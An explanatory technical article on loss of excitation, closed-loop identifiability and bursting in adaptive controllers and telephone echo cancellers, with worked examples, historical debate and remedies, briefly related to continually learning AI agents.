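# Loss of excitation and identifiability in continually learning agents

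## What is excitation, and why does good control reduce it?

An adaptive controller estimates the behaviour of a system while running it, and adjusts itself to the estimate. For example, an autopilot might estimate in flight how strongly the aircraft responds to its rudder, and size its corrections to match. Control engineers call the controlled system, here the aircraft, the plant. The controller learns about the plant only from the signals that pass between them, and excitation is the variety in those signals. If the plant's input and output stay the same all day, the controller learns how the plant behaves at that one setting and very little else.

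Good control conflicts with learning because it holds the plant steady, and steady signals carry little information. The controller's estimate of the plant can then drift far from the truth while nothing looks wrong. Some adaptive systems have behaved well for a long time and then suddenly become unstable for a while, a failure that engineers call bursting. Reinforcement learners, and AI agents that keep learning in use, also learn from data that their own actions produce, so there is reason to ask whether they can fail in the same way. The underlying question is one of identifiability, or whether the data a learner can obtain would distinguish the true model from its rivals.

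### The adaptive loop

Adaptive control grew largely out of flight control in the 1950s, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). A controller multiplies a measured error by a number, called a gain, to get its correction. Fast aircraft met such a wide range of conditions that a controller with fixed gains worked in only a small part of it. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule, which shifts each controller parameter in whichever direction reduces the gap between the actual and desired outputs. Engineers soon found that the rule could make the control loop unstable, and much of the field spent the next two decades working on proofs of stability.

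An adaptive loop has three parts. The estimator holds a model of the plant with unknown parameters. At each step it compares the plant's latest output with the model's prediction and adjusts its parameter estimates to reduce the difference. The control calculation then finds a control law that would suit a plant with exactly those parameter values. The controller applies that law to the latest measurement and sends the resulting input to the plant, whose response becomes the estimator's next piece of data. The current estimate therefore influences the data that will later correct it.

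Most such designs use certainty equivalence, in which the designer solves the control problem for a known plant and then uses the current estimates as if they were the true parameters. This keeps the calculation manageable and often works well, but it ignores how uncertain the estimates are. A given estimate leads to the same input whether it is accurate to one per cent or little better than a guess. Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that in practice designers look first for a control law that keeps the loop stable, then for accurate parameters, and last for optimal performance. A stable loop with wrong parameters is therefore ordinary and does not mean the controller was badly designed.

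In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to earn more. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that is often a neural network and that corresponds to the control law in an adaptive loop. *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control* (Sutton et al., 1992) connected the two fields decades ago.

The closest modern relative of the adaptive controller is the continually learning agent, an AI agent that undergoes lasting updates while deployed. Developers usually train a model, fix its weights (the numbers inside the neural network) and release it. In a continually learning agent, the weights, a stored memory, the tools or the software around the model can keep changing after release. A modest example is a coding agent that saves notes about a codebase to a file and rereads them the next week, and a stronger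 one is an agent whose developer regularly retrains its weights on records of its recent work. *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measures such learning in six domains, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. Its tasks share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. Agents built on leading models left room for improvement and often overfitted to immediate observations, meaning that they generalised too much from what they had just seen. This weakly suggests that the variety of an agent's experience matters much as it does for a controller.

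### What the signals contain

The smallest useful plant for the algebra has one output y, one input u and two unknown parameters:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

The parameter a is the fraction of the present output that carries over to the next step, and b is how strongly the input acts. The regressor is the list of measured quantities that multiply the unknown parameters, here the pair φ(t) = (y(t), u(t)). The usual estimator, least squares, picks the a and b that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors.

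How well it can do so depends on the information matrix, which adds up the products of the regressor with itself over all N observations:

M = Σ φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

Shifting the parameters by a vector v changes each prediction by φ(t)ᵀv, and the squares of these changes add up to vᵀMv. The data rule out a shift that makes this sum large, because it would spoil the fit, but they provide no evidence about a shift that makes the sum zero, because no prediction changes. When v is a unit eigenvector of M, the sum equals its eigenvalue λ. If the noise has variance σ², the variance of the estimate in that direction is about σ²/λ, which is unbounded when λ is zero.

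If a controller holds the plant at exactly u = 1 and y = 1 for N steps, every regressor is (1, 1), and M is the two-by-two matrix with N in every entry. Its eigenvalues are 2N, along the direction (1, 1), and 0, along the direction (1, −1). The data determine that a + b = 1 but not the difference between a and b, and more steps at the same values would not change this, because the second eigenvalue would stay at zero. The pairs (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1) all fit perfectly, but the plants they describe behave differently when the input drops to zero. The output of the first halves at every step, the output of the second falls by a tenth at every step, and the output of the third grows by a tenth at every step, without limit.

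Real signals are never perfectly constant, so the smaller eigenvalue is usually tiny rather than zero. Suppose y and u fluctuate independently around 1 by about one per cent. The eigenvalues per observation are then roughly 2 and 0.0001, so the estimator needs about 20,000 times as many observations to learn the difference between the parameters as to learn their sum to the same precision.

### Persistent excitation

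Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this situation out. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, state it in continuous time. There must be a window length T and two positive numbers k₁ and k₂ such that, for every starting time t,

k₁·I ≤ ∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ k₂·I, with the integral running from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. The integral is the information matrix of a single window. The lower bound requires every window to carry at least k₁ of information about every direction in parameter space, with no direction left out and no window exempt. The upper bound requires the signals to stay finite. It does mostly technical work, since an estimator cannot run on signals that grow without limit.

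Both bounds affect the speed of learning. For a simple estimator that moves down the gradient of the squared error, Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, derive a guarantee. Write V for half the squared parameter error and m for the largest size the regressor reaches. Then

V(t+T) ≤ [1 − 2k₁² / (m²T(1 + m²T)²)] · V(t)

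Each window shrinks V by at least a fixed fraction. This fraction grows with k₁ and falls if the peak m grows while k₁ stays the same. Larger peaks do not help if they add no excitation in the neglected directions.

If the plant never changes and the estimator keeps all its data, one sufficiently varied stretch is enough, and Cao and colleagues review a family of conditions based on this fact that are weaker than requiring excitation in every window. But adaptive controllers are usually used on plants that age, warm up or change their load. Their estimators discount old data to track new values, commonly by giving each observation a weight that decays with its age. The information from early varied data therefore fades too, and only new varied data can replace it, which is why the stricter condition requires excitation in every window.

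A regressor can keep changing without exciting every direction. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the regressor is (sin t, −sin t), so one component is always the negative of the other. Over half a period the integral equals π/2 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the regressor has no component along (1, 1) in any window. An estimator can therefore learn the difference between the two parameters but never their sum, the reverse of the constant case.

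For linear plants, a signal's variety can be counted as the number of earlier values needed to predict the next one. A constant counts as one, because d(t) = d(t−1). A sinusoid of frequency ω counts as two, because d(t) = 2cos(ω)·d(t−1) − d(t−2). Two sinusoids of different frequencies count as four, and adding a constant makes five. The count equals the number of lines in the signal's spectrum, since a constant has one line, at frequency zero, and a sinusoid has two, at plus and minus its frequency. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) applies this count to controllers that make a plant follow a reference signal. It proves that the parameter estimates converge to their correct values unless the reference's spectrum has fewer lines than there are unknown parameters. With too few lines, the estimates still converge, but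 only to a subspace of parameter values that contains the correct ones.

### How feedback hides the plant

A good controller reduces excitation partly by making the signals small and even. Regulation, for example, aims to hold a plant at a fixed point, where its signals stop varying. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) gives an example in which a state x follows x(t+1) = θx(t) + u(t), with an unknown θ between 0 and 1. An estimator runs a copy of this system with its own value of θ and corrects that value whenever the two states differ. If the input does not keep the system moving, both states decay to zero. The difference between them also decays, so the corrections stop and the estimate can settle at a wrong value.

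Feedback also removes variety in a less obvious way, by tying the input to the state. Take the plant

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise

and the controller u(t) = −k·x(t) with a fixed gain k. Substituting the controller into the plant gives

x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + noise

The data depend on a and b only through the combination a − bk. The noise keeps x moving indefinitely, but the regressor (x, −kx) always lies on one line through the origin. The information matrix is Σx² times the matrix with rows (1, −k) and (−k, k²), which has determinant zero. The eigenvector for eigenvalue zero is (k, 1), so adding γk to a and γ to b, for any number γ, changes nothing that the controller can measure.

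For example, suppose plant P has (a, b) = (1.2, 1) and plant Q has (a, b) = (1.9, 2). With k = 0.7, the loop around P has coefficient 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and the loop around Q has coefficient 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5. Both loops perform well, halving every disturbance at each step. From the same start and with the same noise, they produce identical states and inputs, so an engineer cannot tell which plant is in use even from years of data at this gain. If the gain is raised to 1.5, the coefficient for P becomes −0.3, and disturbances die out faster than before. The coefficient for Q becomes −1.1, so each disturbance grows by ten per cent and changes sign at every step, passing ten times its original size after 25 steps. P is stable for any gain between 0.2 and 2.2, but Q is stable only for gains between 0.45 and 1.45.

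The line of plants that fit those data also contains (0.5, 0), a plant that settles by itself and is unaffected by the input. Someone who accepted that model might switch the controller off as useless. If the real plant were P, its state would then grow by a fifth at every step.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, use an example of this form to clear up what they describe as confusion about experiments on running systems. They point out that knowing the controller's gain k doesn't help, because a − 0.7b = 0.5 is still one equation in two unknowns. They also describe a worse problem with methods that look for correlations between input and output without imposing an order of cause and effect. Applied naively to a feedback loop, these methods return the inverse of the controller. Here they would yield x = −u/0.7, which is exactly true but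 contains no information about the plant.

For plants with many states, control theorists call a change in the model an invisible direction if it leaves the data unchanged under the current way of acting. In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) shows that for a plant with matrices A and B under the feedback u = −Kx, a parameter change v is invisible when A[v] − B[v]K = 0, where A[v] and B[v] are the changes that v makes in the two matrices. The scalar case meets this condition because γk − γk = 0. Liu proves that, if the noise distribution is sufficiently regular, the invisible directions are exactly those with zero Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) also uses the term for changes that do not alter the distribution of the data under a fixed controller.

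### What restores identifiability

Noise in the input makes it possible to tell P from Q, but noise in the plant's own dynamics does not, because the controller responds to every movement of x with the same proportional input. Suppose an imperfect actuator adds a random error d(t) to the command, and the controller records the input that actually reaches the plant. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·d(t) + noise, so b can be estimated separately. If the actuator error is a tenth the size of the plant noise, the standard error of b after N steps is about 10/√N. After 1,600 steps it is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell b = 1 from b = 2 with fair confidence. Adding such a signal on purpose is called probing.

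Plant noise alone can be enough to identify the plant when the controller has memory or delay. If the controller responds one step late, with u(t) = −k·x(t−1), the loop is x(t+1) = a·x(t) − bk·x(t−1) + noise. Here a and bk multiply different measurements, so the data determine both. With k = 0.7, the coefficients are 1.2 and −0.7 for P, and 1.9 and −1.4 for Q, though the delay also makes the loop around Q unstable. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves a condition of this kind for a broad class of linear models. With a constant target and no added signal, the data suffice if the controller's order or delay is high enough relative to the plant's. When that condition fails, adding a sufficiently varied signal always makes the data sufficient.

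A changing target helps because the input is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state. If the controller steers towards a target r, so that u = −k(x − r), the loop becomes x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + bk·r(t) + noise, and changing r changes x by an amount that depends on b. Even a constant nonzero target helps distinguish P from Q. With r = 1 and k = 0.7, the state of P averages 1.4 and the state of Q averages 2.8. An unknown constant disturbance could produce the same offset, but a moving target distinguishes the two explanations.

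The designer of an adaptive loop controls only the reference, but the regressor also contains signals that the loop itself generates. Jenkins and colleagues show that a persistently exciting reference guarantees excitation of the regressor only to a degree that depends on where the loop starts. The errors converge to zero from any start, but there are regions far from the correct values where they shrink arbitrarily slowly. An engineer who checked only the reference would expect quick learning there.

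Gustavsson and colleagues suggest changing the controller to solve the problem in their example. If the loop runs at k = 0.7 for a while and then at k = 0.8, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if the plant is P, or to 0.3 if it is Q. Dividing the drop by the 0.1 change in gain gives b = 1 or b = 2, which then determines a. Both gains are safe for both plants, so the parameters can be identified with little sacrifice in control.

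P and Q look alike only at a gain of 0.7, so someone who knew that the plant was one of these two could identify it using any other fixed gain. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (Battistelli and Tesi, 2015) shows that almost any single linear controller is enough to distinguish a finite list of possible plants, but that a single fixed controller is generally not enough when the parameters can vary continuously, because each gain has its own line of indistinguishable plants. Switching between controllers solves this problem. If the uncertainty has M dimensions, almost any choice of 2M + 1 controllers is enough, and often fewer will do, as the two gains above did. The paper also proves that, under a suitable stability condition, a designer can find such a set that keeps the plant stable in normal operation.

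An adaptive controller changes its gain whenever its estimate changes, which automatically provides some of this variety. As the estimate settles, the gain stops changing and new data fall on a single line again. An estimator that discounts old data then gradually loses the information from the earlier gain changes.

Feedback does not always hinder learning. Gustavsson and colleagues found that estimates made with the controller connected are not necessarily less accurate than estimates made without it, and that the most informative experiment may require feedback. Engineers often can't disconnect the controller anyway, for security or production reasons, and in economic and biological systems the feedback may be inherent.

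### Three reasons for a wrong model

A model can be wrong because there is too little data, because the data lacks variety, or because no model of the chosen kind fits the plant. People easily confuse these problems, which need different fixes.

Too little data is the simplest problem. If the signals are varied, taking four times as many observations halves the typical error in every parameter. An engineer who has ten noisy readings of P under a changing gain only needs to take more.

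Collecting more data doesn't help if the data lack the right variety, and varying the inputs doesn't always provide it. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) describes a linear plant with three state variables and two inputs. The third variable depends only on itself, with coefficient 3, so neither input affects it. If it starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the inputs are, and a record of any length from that start reveals nothing about how the variable grows or how it affects the other two. A run that starts with the third variable at a nonzero value does reveal this.

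Neural networks can also lack excitation, even when the training data seem rich. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layer before it. Nar and Sastry argue that these outputs become low-dimensional during ordinary training, however many examples the training set holds, so the training error can reach zero with parameters that predict poorly on new inputs. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, examine multilayer networks that keep updating in use. They find that the prediction error can vanish without the parameters settling, because many parameter settings can give the same output. To remove this freedom, they add persistent excitation and damping, a steady pull on the parameters. Some of the freedom is harmless, because some settings compute the same output for every possible input. But settings that agree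 only on the inputs seen so far, like P and Q, will differ on others.

The remaining problem is that the model class may not contain the plant. Suppose the output is u², but the estimator fits y = cu. Data at u = 1 give c = 1, and data at u = 2 give c = 2. A least-squares fit to equal numbers of both gives c = 1.8, with errors of −0.8 at u = 1 and +0.4 at u = 2. More data do not shrink these errors, and more varied inputs only make them easier to see, so removing them requires a better model.

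This fault can't be detected from uniform data either. If every input is u = 1, the straight line fits the parabola perfectly, so there is no residual error to show that the line is wrong at u = 2. Gustavsson and colleagues draw a related conclusion about plants under fixed linear feedback. Whether the data identify the plant depends on its true order (roughly, how far back its memory reaches), and the experimenter cannot test that order afterwards from the same data. The experimenter has to know the order beforehand or run the loop differently.

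## How does lost information lead to a sudden burst?

An adaptive controller recalculates its gain from its current estimate, and uniform data let that estimate move in directions that the data don't constrain. The gain changes with the estimate and can eventually reach a value that makes the real plant unstable. Uniform data do no immediate harm to a controller with a fixed gain, such as the one that runs P and Q equally well at k = 0.7.

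Around 1980, engineers reported adaptive controllers that ran well for about a week and then began to oscillate, but they could not yet explain why. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the early accounts to Morris and colleagues in 1977 and Fortescue and colleagues in 1981. The control theorist Brian Anderson gave the standard explanation in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). He showed that several widely known estimation algorithms can burst when their signals lack persistent excitation, and recommended inputs with rich spectra as the remedy.

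### From drift to burst and back

A plant with one input and one output is enough to show the mechanism:

dy/dt + c·y = b·u

Suppose the designer wants the output to approach a constant target r at speed d, so that any deviation shrinks like e^(−dt). Using the estimates b̂ and ĉ as if they were true, the controller applies

u = [d·r − (d − ĉ)·y] / b̂

Substituting this into the plant gives

dy/dt = −[c + (b/b̂)(d − ĉ)]·y + (b·d/b̂)·r

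The number that multiplies y is the pole of the closed loop. Deviations behave like e^(pole × t), so they die out if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive.

Once the output rests at the target, dy/dt is zero and the plant equation reduces to c·y = b·u. The data then determine the ratio b/c and nothing else. If the estimator gets this ratio right, bĉ/b̂ equals c, two terms in the bracket cancel, and the true pole is

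−b·d/b̂

The designer intended −d, and the loop has that pole only if b̂ happens to equal b. With b = c = 1 and d = 3, the data keep the estimates on the line b̂ = ĉ, and three points on it give very different loops:

| Estimates b̂ = ĉ | Feedback gain (d − ĉ)/b̂ | True pole | Input that holds y at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | r |
| 0.3 | 9 | −10 | r |
| −0.1 | −31 | +30 | r |

At the target, every pair on the line leads to the same input and predicts the same output. Disturbances and measurement noise therefore move the estimate along the line, and no prediction error corrects it. If noise shifts b̂ by 0.0015 each second in a random direction, a net move from 1 to −0.1 typically takes about (1.1/0.0015)² seconds, or six days.

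Before the burst, performance can seem to improve to an engineer watching only the output. At b̂ = 0.3, the loop removes disturbances more than three times as fast as the designer intended. But the feedback gain has also risen from 2 to 9, so measurement noise moves the actuator more than four times as much. This makes the input a better warning than the output.

As b̂ approaches zero, the gain grows without limit, and details the model leaves out start to matter. An unmodelled delay of 0.05 time units is harmless at a gain of 2 but makes this loop unstable once b̂ falls to about 0.09. Without any delay, the loop stays stable until an update pushes b̂ below zero, which reverses the sign of the feedback. At b̂ = −0.1, a deviation grows a thousandfold in 0.23 time units.

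The growing deviation supplies the information that the estimator was missing. With the estimates at −0.1, the controller applies u = 31y − 30r. If the output is r + e, the input is r + 31e, so the regressor (y, u) is r·(1, 1) + e·(1, 31), which has components in two directions. The observed growth rate of 30 implies that 31b − c = 30. The resting data already implied that b = c, and only b = c = 1 satisfies both equations. Once the estimator corrects itself, the pole returns to −3 and the deviation dies out. The signals are then uniform again, and the drift resumes.

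Annaswamy and Fradkov describe Anderson's example, in which a controller holds a discrete-time plant at a target of 1. The problem begins when the drifting estimate brings the loop coefficient close to −1, the value at which each deviation repeats at full size with the opposite sign. A small disturbance then sets off an oscillation, which readjusts the estimates until they settle at new constant values that may again be wrong.

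An arbitrarily small disturbance can cause the drift. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves this for a broad class of estimators by constructing the worst case. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ₀ any wrong value. Their predictions differ by φᵀ(θ₀ − θ*), which is within the permitted disturbance if the regressor φ is small enough. A disturbance equal to this difference makes the plant's output identical to that of a plant with parameters θ₀, and the estimator converges to θ₀. When the signals later become strong, the prediction error is about their size times the parameter error. A smaller disturbance therefore requires weaker signals and a longer quiet period, but the burst is just as large.

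Tsakalis also considers the reverse case, in which the plant changes while the estimate stays fixed. While the input is close to zero, a slow change in the plant does not show up in the prediction error, and the burst occurs when excitation returns. An engineer who saw only the failure might blame the new input, although the mismatch had been growing for some time.

### A correct output from a wrong estimate

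Drift need not be random. In the slides of Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, a constant offset pulls the estimate steadily to a wrong value. The plant is

y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t)

and the estimator's model leaves out the offset a. The controller aims at a target y₀ with u(t) = −θ̂(t)·y(t) + y₀. At each step the estimator finds its prediction error,

ε = y(t+1) − u(t) − θ̂(t)·y(t)

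and adds to its estimate the correction

γ·ε·y(t) / (α + y(t)²)

Here γ sets the speed of adaptation and α keeps the denominator away from zero. Åström takes θ₀ = 1.5, y₀ = 1, a = 0.9 and α = γ = 0.1.

The system comes to rest when the prediction error is zero and the output is constant, which requires y = y₀ and θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀. With these numbers, the output is exactly 1 and the control error is zero, but the estimate is 2.4, which is 60 per cent above the true parameter of 1.5. At a constant output of 1, a parameter of 1.5 with an offset of 0.9 gives the same result as a parameter of 2.4 with no offset, so the estimator includes the offset in its parameter estimate.

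Whether the system stays there depends on how small deviations behave. Write p for a deviation of the output from 1, and q for a deviation of the estimate from its resting value. To first order,

p(t+1) = −a·p(t) − q(t)

q(t+1) = −g·a·p(t) + (1 − g)·q(t)

with g = γ/(α + 1) = 1/11. The growth factors λ of this pair of equations solve

λ² − (1 − g − a)·λ − a = 0

and the resting point is stable if both solutions lie between −1 and 1. As a increases, one of them reaches −1. Putting λ = −1 into the equation gives 2 − g − 2a = 0, so stability ends at

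a = 1 − g/2 = 21/22 ≈ 0.955

At Åström's value of a = 0.9, the factors are about 0.953 and −0.944, and deviations shrink by about five per cent a step. At a = 0.98, the negative factor is −1.026, so deviations alternate in sign and grow by 2.6 per cent a step. If the estimate were frozen at its resting value, the loop would remain stable until a reached 1, so continued adaptation makes the loop fail at a slightly lower a.

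Large deviations correct the estimate. When y is large, the offset is negligible compared with θ₀·y, and each update removes up to a tenth of the parameter error. The estimate falls back towards 1.5, where the loop is very stable, and the output settles. As the output becomes constant, the estimator again absorbs the offset into the parameter estimate, which climbs back towards the unstable range.

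This estimator has a single parameter, so a constant nonzero output is enough for persistent excitation. Bursts still happen when this condition holds, because the model lacks a term that the plant has. *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (España and Praly, 1993) studies essentially the same loop and concludes that bursts can persist under a persistently exciting reference if the reference is too weak. The behavior depends on the ratio of the target to the disturbance. For small disturbances, a ratio above 1 gives a stable resting point and no bursts. Between 0 and 1, bursts may occur, but the simulations suggest that they gradually give way to a regular two-step oscillation. Between −1 and 0, where the target and disturbance have opposite signs, some solutions grow without bound and bursting can continue indefinitely.

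A regulator usually works close to the boundaries between these cases because its target and disturbance are both near zero, so a small change in either can change their ratio a lot. España and Praly also show why the quiet periods are so much longer than the bursts. The output grows rapidly, the estimate returns to the stable range and the output falls sharply, all within a short time. The estimate then moves slowly along the stable range, at a speed proportional to the square of the disturbance. With the ratio held fixed, halving the disturbance makes the quiet period about four times as long.

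### Forgetting and wind-up

Estimators that discount old data add a further danger. With a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1, the information matrix follows

M(t) = λ·M(t−1) + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

In a neglected direction, no new information replaces what fades, so the information shrinks by a factor of λ at every step and the algorithm's variance for the estimate grows by a factor of 1/λ. Engineers call this growth covariance wind-up. *Stability of Supervised Adaptive Control* (Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie, 2007) uses a least-squares update of this kind, which divides the covariance matrix by λ after subtracting a term for the new data. With λ = 0.98, the variance after 200 steps without excitation is 1/0.98²⁰⁰, or about 57 times its initial value, and after 500 steps it is about 24,000 times its initial value.

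The estimate itself need not move during wind-up. The algorithm becomes extremely sensitive, because it gives new data a weight that grows with the variance. In one dimension, with variance P and unit noise, a prediction error moves the estimate by

P·φ / (λ + P·φ²)

times the error. Take a faint signal φ = 0.1. With P = 1, an error of 1 moves the estimate by 0.10. After 200 quiet steps P is 57, and the same error moves it by 3.7. A bit of noise that would once have been harmless can now throw the parameters far from the truth in a single update.

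Some sensitivity after a quiet period is reasonable, since the plant may have changed. But the assigned variance grows at the same rate whether or not the plant has changed, and under certainty equivalence the controller still treats the new estimate as if it were exact. Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie limit wind-up by keeping the covariance matrix between fixed bounds. The upper bound keeps the sensitivity from growing without limit, but it does not restore the lost information.

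### Bursting on telephone lines

Bursts also occurred in the field outside industrial control, in telephone networks. A device called a hybrid connects a subscriber's two-wire line to the four-wire network and lets some of the incoming speech leak back as an echo. An adaptive echo canceller estimates the echo with a filter and subtracts it. The leaked signal can travel round the circuit and return to the canceller, so the filter is in a feedback loop even though nobody designed it as a controller.

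When telephone companies began to use echo cancellers on shorter circuits, the devices generally worked but sometimes burst. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) describes long periods of successful cancellation alternating with short periods of wildly oscillating signals. The authors analysed two simplified models with constant and sinusoidal inputs and traced the bursts to an imbalance of excitation and the feedback loop around the adaptive filter. Neither is unusual in a telephone call, where one person often talks while the other listens.

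Sethares and Mareels (1991), in *Dynamics of an adaptive hybrid*, asked why some of these bursts stop by themselves. They varied the adaptation step size and the ratio of the two inputs in a simplified model. At some settings, the bursts die away as the system slowly approaches a periodic orbit. At others, the bursts continue because the system settles into a stable aperiodic orbit or a strange attractor, a bounded pattern that never repeats. A quiet period after several bursts is therefore weak evidence that the bursting has ended. Wang (1993), in *Practical adaptive hybrids with no bursting*, simulated several modified cancellation algorithms on realistic hybrids as well as the simple ones in the literature.

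### The Rohrs dispute

Engineers were reporting bursts at a time when theorists had just proved that adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain structural facts about the plant, including its relative degree, which governs how far the output can lag behind the input at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) challenged that assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They argued that every physical plant has fast dynamics that the model omits and is subject to disturbances, so the published algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

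Their argument starts from how these algorithms adjust a gain, which changes at a rate proportional to the output error times a measured signal. If a disturbance puts a sinusoid of the same frequency into both, with amplitudes A and C and phase difference ψ, their product has the average ½·A·C·cos ψ. The integrator accumulates this average, so the gain acquires a term that grows linearly with time. Since A and C are both proportional to the disturbance's amplitude, the drift is proportional to the square of that amplitude, and the time to instability is inversely proportional to it. This agrees with the scaling that España and Praly later found in their discrete example. Reducing the disturbance by filtering postpones the failure but does not prevent it.

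Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that looks first-order but has two extra, well-damped fast modes. With a constant reference of 2 and an output disturbance of 0.5·sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation while a feedback gain drifted, until the loop went unstable. With a reference of zero and a constant disturbance of 3, the output again settled for a long time before failing. When they made the neglected modes less damped, a disturbance of 0.1·sin 8t caused instability in about the same time as 0.5·sin 8t had. With constant references, they found no disturbance frequency at which the loop could counteract the drift.

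These algorithms have a second fault, separate from lost excitation. A varied input can destabilize them if it contains frequencies where the model is wrong. Rohrs and colleagues drove the loop with the reference 0.3 + 1.85·sin 16.1t, whose three spectral lines are enough, by the usual count, for two unknown parameters. The loop still went unstable, because 16.1 radians per second is the frequency at which the neglected dynamics make the feedback reinforce errors instead of correcting them. With 0.3 + 2·sin 8t, a slightly larger signal at a lower frequency, the loop showed no instability.

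Anderson answered in a 1982 conference paper that sufficient excitation makes the ideal adaptive loop exponentially stable, and that an exponentially stable loop tolerates some modelling error and disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues agreed but replied that these tolerances may be extremely small, and that the excitation must be strong at low frequencies. They called excitation a stabilising influence in a delicate trade-off and warned against treating it as a panacea.

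In *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, which the journal printed beside the paper, Åström (1985) agreed that the simulated failures were real and explained them by averaging the equations over time. With a step reference, the resting points of the two gains form a line, and disturbances move the gains along it. With a sinusoidal reference, there is only one resting point, and its stability depends on the frequency. Åström blamed the way people used the algorithms, and said engineers should monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, either add a perturbation or switch the adaptation off. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data", and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment". The two sides published *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* together the same year (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

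The disagreement was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. Both sides agreed that these algorithms drift when the reference is constant and there is a disturbance. Rohrs thought this made them unfit for use without safety nets, such as a switch to a stable backup controller, while Åström's remedy was to supervise them.

### Bursts without lost information

A burst in a record does not prove that the controller had lost information. Åström's slides give a random model that has no estimator at all:

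dx = −x·dt + x·dw₁ + dw₂

The term −x·dt pulls x towards zero. The noise w₂ disturbs x directly, and w₁ disturbs the strength of the pull. In an adaptive loop, sensor noise enters the controller's gains through the adaptation and produces a similar random coefficient. Let r₁₁ and r₂₂ be the variances of the two noises per unit of time. If the noises are independent, the long-run variance of x is

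r₂₂ / (2 − r₁₁)

With r₁₁ = 0, the variance of x is half of r₂₂. With r₁₁ = 1.9 it is ten times r₂₂, and as r₁₁ approaches 2 it grows without limit. The distribution of x becomes sharply peaked with fat tails, so x stays near zero most of the time and occasionally makes a large excursion. If the two noises are strongly correlated, the excursions are mostly in one direction.

From the outside, these bursts look much like Anderson's cycle, but they come from short runs of unfavorable values in the random coefficient, not from drifting estimates or a direction that lacks data. Richer inputs would not prevent them, although slower adaptation might, because it lets less sensor noise into the gains. An engineer would have to look at the parameter estimates between bursts to tell the two apart. In Anderson's cycle, the estimates move steadily or wander far from the true values before the output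 changes, whereas in the random model the coefficient fluctuates constantly around the same average.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze adaptation when excitation is low. In the example with b = c = 1 and d = 3, freezing the estimates at 1 would keep the pole at −3 as long as the plant stayed the same. If c later changed from 1 to −3, the pole would move to +1 and nothing would correct it. Freezing therefore works only if there is a reliable way to detect when learning should restart.

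A dead zone automates part of that decision by ignoring prediction errors below a threshold. In Åström's example, a threshold just above 0.9 would let the estimate stay at the correct 1.5, but the controller would not correct the offset, so the output would settle at 1.9 instead of the target of 1. Without the dead zone, the output is right but the parameter estimate is wrong. España and Praly calculate that the zone must be at least as wide as the size of the disturbance plus the size of the target, also 1.9 in this example, to guarantee that the estimate never leaves the stable range. A narrower zone may work in practice, but the drift continues if the zone is too narrow. Choosing the width also requires a bound on the disturbance. Tsakalis adds that a dead zone does not protect against large errors if the plant slowly changes.

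Leakage pulls the estimates steadily towards chosen reference values. Suppose the data correct an estimate towards its true value θ₀ at rate m, and the leak pulls it towards zero at rate σ. The estimate settles at m·θ₀/(m + σ). With θ₀ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, this is 1.36 under strong excitation (m = 1), a modest bias, but 0.14 under weak excitation (m = 0.01). In Åström's plant, an estimate of 0.14 would leave a loop coefficient of 1.5 − 0.14 = 1.36, which is unstable. A leak towards a badly chosen value can therefore replace random drift with steady drift towards that value. *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage* (Rey, Bitmead and Johnson, 1991) reports bursts in simple models of adaptive control, echo cancellation and prediction when the inputs were not persistently exciting.

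Projection moves any estimate that leaves a permitted set back to the edge of that set. In the example with b = c = 1 and d = 3, an engineer who knew that b was at least 0.5 could keep b̂ above 0.5. The pole would then stay between −6 and zero, so drift along the line b̂ = ĉ could not destabilise the loop. This method requires prior knowledge of the plant. If the permitted set includes values that destabilise the plant, projection limits the size of a burst, but Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie note that the estimation never stops and bursts may persist.

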